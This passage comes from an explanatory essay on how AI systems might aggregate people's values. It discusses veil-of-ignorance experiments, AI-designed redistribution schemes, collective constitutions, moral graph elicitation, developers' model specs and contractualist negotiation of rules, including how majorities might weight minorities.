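The participants' motives are also uncertain. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a decision accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants wrote these explanations after choosing, so someone who had picked "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" as insurance against getting a poor field might still have called it fair. In the fourth study, the veil still made people more likely to help the worst off, even though they knew there was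 nobody else to be fair to. When the researchers removed the verbal descriptions in the fifth study, the veil no longer had a reliable effect. The wording seems to have partly influenced people's choices, as it did in the redistribution experiments when experimenters made one option more prominent.

Behind the veil, even a selfish person has reason to consider every position, so her tastes lead her to something like Harsanyi's ethical preferences. Participants who cared about fairness could also choose according to their values. But no participant could express values about values, because Weidinger and colleagues had already decided that people's own positions shouldn't influence the choice, and offered only two principles. Earlier experiments by others had found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total.

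### Voting on a scheme designed by AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let an AI system design the options and asked people to vote on them. In their first three experiments, nearly 4,800 people played in groups of four. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Everyone decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out using a redistribution scheme.

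The AI system's scheme competed with three others:

- The strict egalitarian scheme gives everyone an equal share of the fund.
- The libertarian scheme gives each player 1.6 times what she put in.
- The liberal egalitarian scheme rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, so giving 2 coins out of 4 earns as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose one player has 10 coins, the others have 4 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows to 35.2 coins. Under the libertarian scheme, the rich player gets 16 and the others get 6.4 each. Under either egalitarian scheme, everyone gets 8.8, but the rich player would have done better by keeping her 10 coins. If a scheme takes too much from her, she may therefore stop contributing.

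To find a more popular scheme, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained another system to design schemes that would win these simulated players' votes. The resulting scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

Real players then tried pairs of schemes and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI system's scheme won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 61% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47% against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which was too close to 50% to tell which one players preferred. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people to redistribute the coins and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Players preferred the AI system's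 scheme to the trained people's decisions by 62% to 38%.

These votes show which scheme people liked, but are weaker evidence of which one they thought just. In pilot experiments, the best predictor of a player's vote was her own payout divided by her starting coins, so Koster and colleagues made the simulated players vote on that ratio alone. The real players could vote for any reason, but the system had designed its scheme to satisfy tastes about one's own payout.

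The simulated votes also gave more weight to coins that went to poorer players. An extra coin raises the ratio of a player's payout to their starting coins by 0.5 if they started with 2 coins and by 0.1 if they started with 10. When players are nearly undecided, giving the coin to the poorer one does about five times as much to win votes. The system learned this weighting because the experimenters rewarded it for winning votes, though nobody had argued that a poor player's coin should count for five times as much.

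Three poor players can outvote one rich player, and *Deep mechanism design*, a later article about the same game, notes that the poorer majority dislikes libertarian redistribution. But the majority could also lose by taking too much. Koster and colleagues trained another system on simulated players who sought only to maximise their own returns. When starting amounts were unequal, its scheme gave most of the fund to the poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone, and the original scheme won 57% of the votes against it.

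The rich player could protect herself because the others needed her coins, but many minorities have nothing similar to withhold. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protections for minorities into the system's goal, as many countries build them into law. Someone would then have to choose those protections without relying only on a majority vote.

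### Writing principles together

A chatbot needs principles for situations that investment games don't cover. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write such principles, using a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned proposals with broad support into a list of principles, or constitution, and trained a language model on it. In their tests, the model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed equally well in language and mathematics.

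The participants were saying how a chatbot should treat people in general, so most of their proposals expressed values. But principles that win broad support are often too vague to settle a conflict. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of "The AI should be fun", which they think cannot be applied across different situations and people. They also warn that people asked for their values often answer with slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political side more than a considered view.

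Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used a language model to help groups find common ground. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The model drafted statements for the group, the members criticised them, and the model produced a revised version. In experiments published in 2024 with more than 5,000 participants, people tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. This process collected people's values and their reasons for them. Successful statements included the minority's objections while respecting the majority's position. If Cal were outvoted on whether Unequal is just, a statement of this kind would record his objection but would not change the result of the vote.

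Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues asked people to compare values, using a method called moral graph elicitation. Edelman and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in giving her good advice. Someone who first answered "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might decide on reflection that the girl should be able to consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

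Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation. Their answers form a graph with arrows pointing towards the values judged wiser, and an algorithm identifies which values rank highest. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and the result fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked highest.

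This method comes closest to collecting what Arrow called values about values. But the 89% figure, which comes from the method's developers, some of whom also wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, reflects agreement about advice more than agreement about abortion. Two participants who disagree about whether abortion is permissible can both want the girl to consult people she trusts. That may be enough for a chatbot, which doesn't have to decide whether abortion should be legal, but it would not be enough for a government choosing between Equal and Unequal. After reflection, Cal might want officials to notice when people feel humiliated, and Ann might want them to notice effort, but the officials would still have to set a tax rate.

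### Recording why people hold their values

*Full-Stack Alignment* is a research programme that extends this approach to companies, markets and governments. Edelman and colleagues argue that information about what people value gets lost as it passes between institutions. For example, someone wants meaningful contact with friends, but a recommendation system records how long she scrolls, its owner counts daily users, and investors look at revenue. Each institution may do well by its own measure while she gets less of what she wanted.

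Edelman and colleagues want to replace both preference rankings and unstructured text with "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. For example, one group may rank free speech above the removal of harmful posts because it helps people discover the truth, while another may rank removal higher because it protects people's dignity. The rankings alone look like a difference in taste. If the reasons are recorded too, the groups can argue about them and perhaps find a rule that serves both.

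Such a record would help with Cal, whose objection to the gap is easy to mistake for envy. But it also requires deciding what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues discuss one view on which designers should leave out wants that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. Cal's belief in equality would then count, but Ann's wish for a higher income would not. Bergson's function counts her wish and ignores his belief. A planner who must divide incomes needs to know about both, because Ann's income may pay for things that matter to her as much as justice matters to Cal.

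The programme makes ambitious proposals for institutions. AI agents could negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much their customers' lives improve. Others could represent citizens in regulatory decisions made too quickly for public debate, by applying the citizens' recorded values to the new case. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical. An agent that applies Ann's and Cal's values to a new tax would also face the same difficulty as coherent extrapolated volition, which is that people with different values may still disagree after careful thought.

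### What developers write down

For now, developers mostly describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Both companies want their systems to help users without harming other people. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, for example, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side when negotiating on someone's behalf, but not to represent that side's interests. In versions of the Model Spec from 2025, OpenAI gave users considerable control but asked its models to respect other people's privacy and authors' rights.

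These documents therefore give third parties some standing, but less than users. That is reasonable for an assistant, just as a lawyer may favour her client without lying to the other side. But a rule in plain language often doesn't settle how much harm to others is too much. Edelman and colleagues describe a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The other students, who did the work themselves, also have an interest in how the system responds, and an instruction to "be helpful to users" doesn't protect them.

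In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the Spec, and it made some changes where they didn't. This gave the public some influence, but OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. Participants' agreement with a finished document can't show that they would have written the same one.

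### Negotiating the rules

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiated standards for AI systems, under which the developer would not have the final say. They call their approach contractualist, after theories that base moral rules on what people could agree to. Different systems would have different rules. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should avoid harmful language.

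Their case is partly practical. No company has an incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, and a system that claimed to would probably serve its creators' values. People can agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on a scale that ranks every possible outcome. They may also support the same rule for different reasons. Ann and Cal could both want an AI tax adviser to refuse to hide income, Ann because fraud is dishonest and Cal because it widens the gap between rich and poor.

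If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designers could use rules people would hypothetically accept. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could also run its own version. But separate versions don't solve the problem when the systems seriously harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement could then lead to conflict or exploitation, though they hope people would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

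Agreement alone doesn't make a rule fair, because some people have better alternatives to agreeing than others. Suppose an AI company and a group of authors can earn 100 by licensing the authors' stories, and they share the gains from cooperation equally. If neither would earn anything without a deal, each gets 50. If the company could earn 60 by using other texts, cooperation adds only 40, so the company gets 80 and the authors get 20. Both sides still gain from the deal, but the authors get less because the company has a better alternative.

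Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this problem. On one account they discuss, an agreement is fair if it leaves everyone better off than they were in a fair starting position. Somebody then has to decide what a fair starting position would be, and Arrow had the same difficulty with changes that hurt nobody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding standard from Rawls and the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, under which developers should be able to justify a system's rules to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

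Scanlon's more demanding standard also offers more to people who take no part in the negotiation. A negotiator who cares only about her own benefit has no reason to include anyone who can't help or harm her, such as a future generation. Under Scanlon's standard, somebody can object on their behalf. But the designer has to choose who speaks for them, as Baum points out. She also has to decide which beings can have objections at all. In Baum's example, a robot that manages livestock and learns only from farmers might treat animals worse than farmhands do, because it would lack the farmhands' sympathy.

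### When the majority thinks a minority should count for less

Consultation can also reveal that people don't want everyone's interests to count equally. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and its jokes about a minority would give 90 of them 1 unit of welfare each, while the other 10 belong to that minority. The result depends on how much the jokes hurt each of the 10. The last column uses one simple version of contractualism, which compares the strongest complaint any single person would have if the developer allowed the jokes with the strongest complaint any single person would have if she banned them.

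| Loss to each of the ten | Majority vote | Sum with equal weights | Strongest individual complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 5 | Allow | Allow | Ban |
| 10 | Allow | Ban | Ban |

If each of the 10 loses 10 units, the total loss of 100 exceeds the majority's gain of 90, so a developer who gives everyone's welfare equal weight would ban the jokes. But suppose she lets the public choose the weights and the majority decides that the minority should count for half as much. The loss then counts as 50, and she allows the jokes. By following people's values about values, she has removed the protection that equal weights gave the minority.

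A developer can prevent this by fixing equal weights before she asks anyone. This imposes a value from outside, but she already assumes that value when she gives everyone an equal say, as the council on Ida's street did. Equal weights still don't protect them from being outnumbered. If each loses 5 units, the total loss is 50 and the sum rule allows the jokes, even though each of them loses five times as much as anyone else gains.

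Contractualism protects them in that case too. Any of the 10 could object that she loses 5 units because of the jokes, while a ban would take only 1 from each of the others. But comparing complaints one at a time would also rule out a feature that gave a million people 1 unit each and took 2 from one person. Contractualists disagree about whether the number of people affected should ever matter in such cases, and most people would probably want it to matter in this one.

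The word "reasonably" also needs explaining. Ida might reject a rule that lets the minority move onto her street, and her unease would be real. To call her objection unreasonable, a contractualist must assume that her neighbours' need for a home matters as much as her own comfort would if their positions were reversed. Contractualism therefore relies on a prior commitment to equality, as the sum rule does, but it gives each person an equal claim to a justification rather than giving each unit of welfare equal weight.

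Both approaches require comparisons between people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a rule for adding up welfare would let a small group decide how to compare everyone's preferences. This is a serious problem for a system that runs a whole economy. But a contractualist who says that the minority's complaint is stronger than the majority's is also comparing people. She needs only a rough comparison and can make it in public, one rule at a time, so people have a better chance to challenge it.

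Cal does better under negotiation than under the sum rule, because he can argue for a rule against widening the gap and may persuade the others. But Ann may be able to veto that rule, and if Unequal is the starting position, her veto keeps Unequal in place.

Developers may not need one approach for every purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which we judge the results. Someone who thinks everyone's welfare should count equally could still support negotiated rules, because no developer can measure the welfare of everyone a system affects. She could then examine who gains and loses under those rules, and reopen the negotiation if a group with little bargaining power has done badly.
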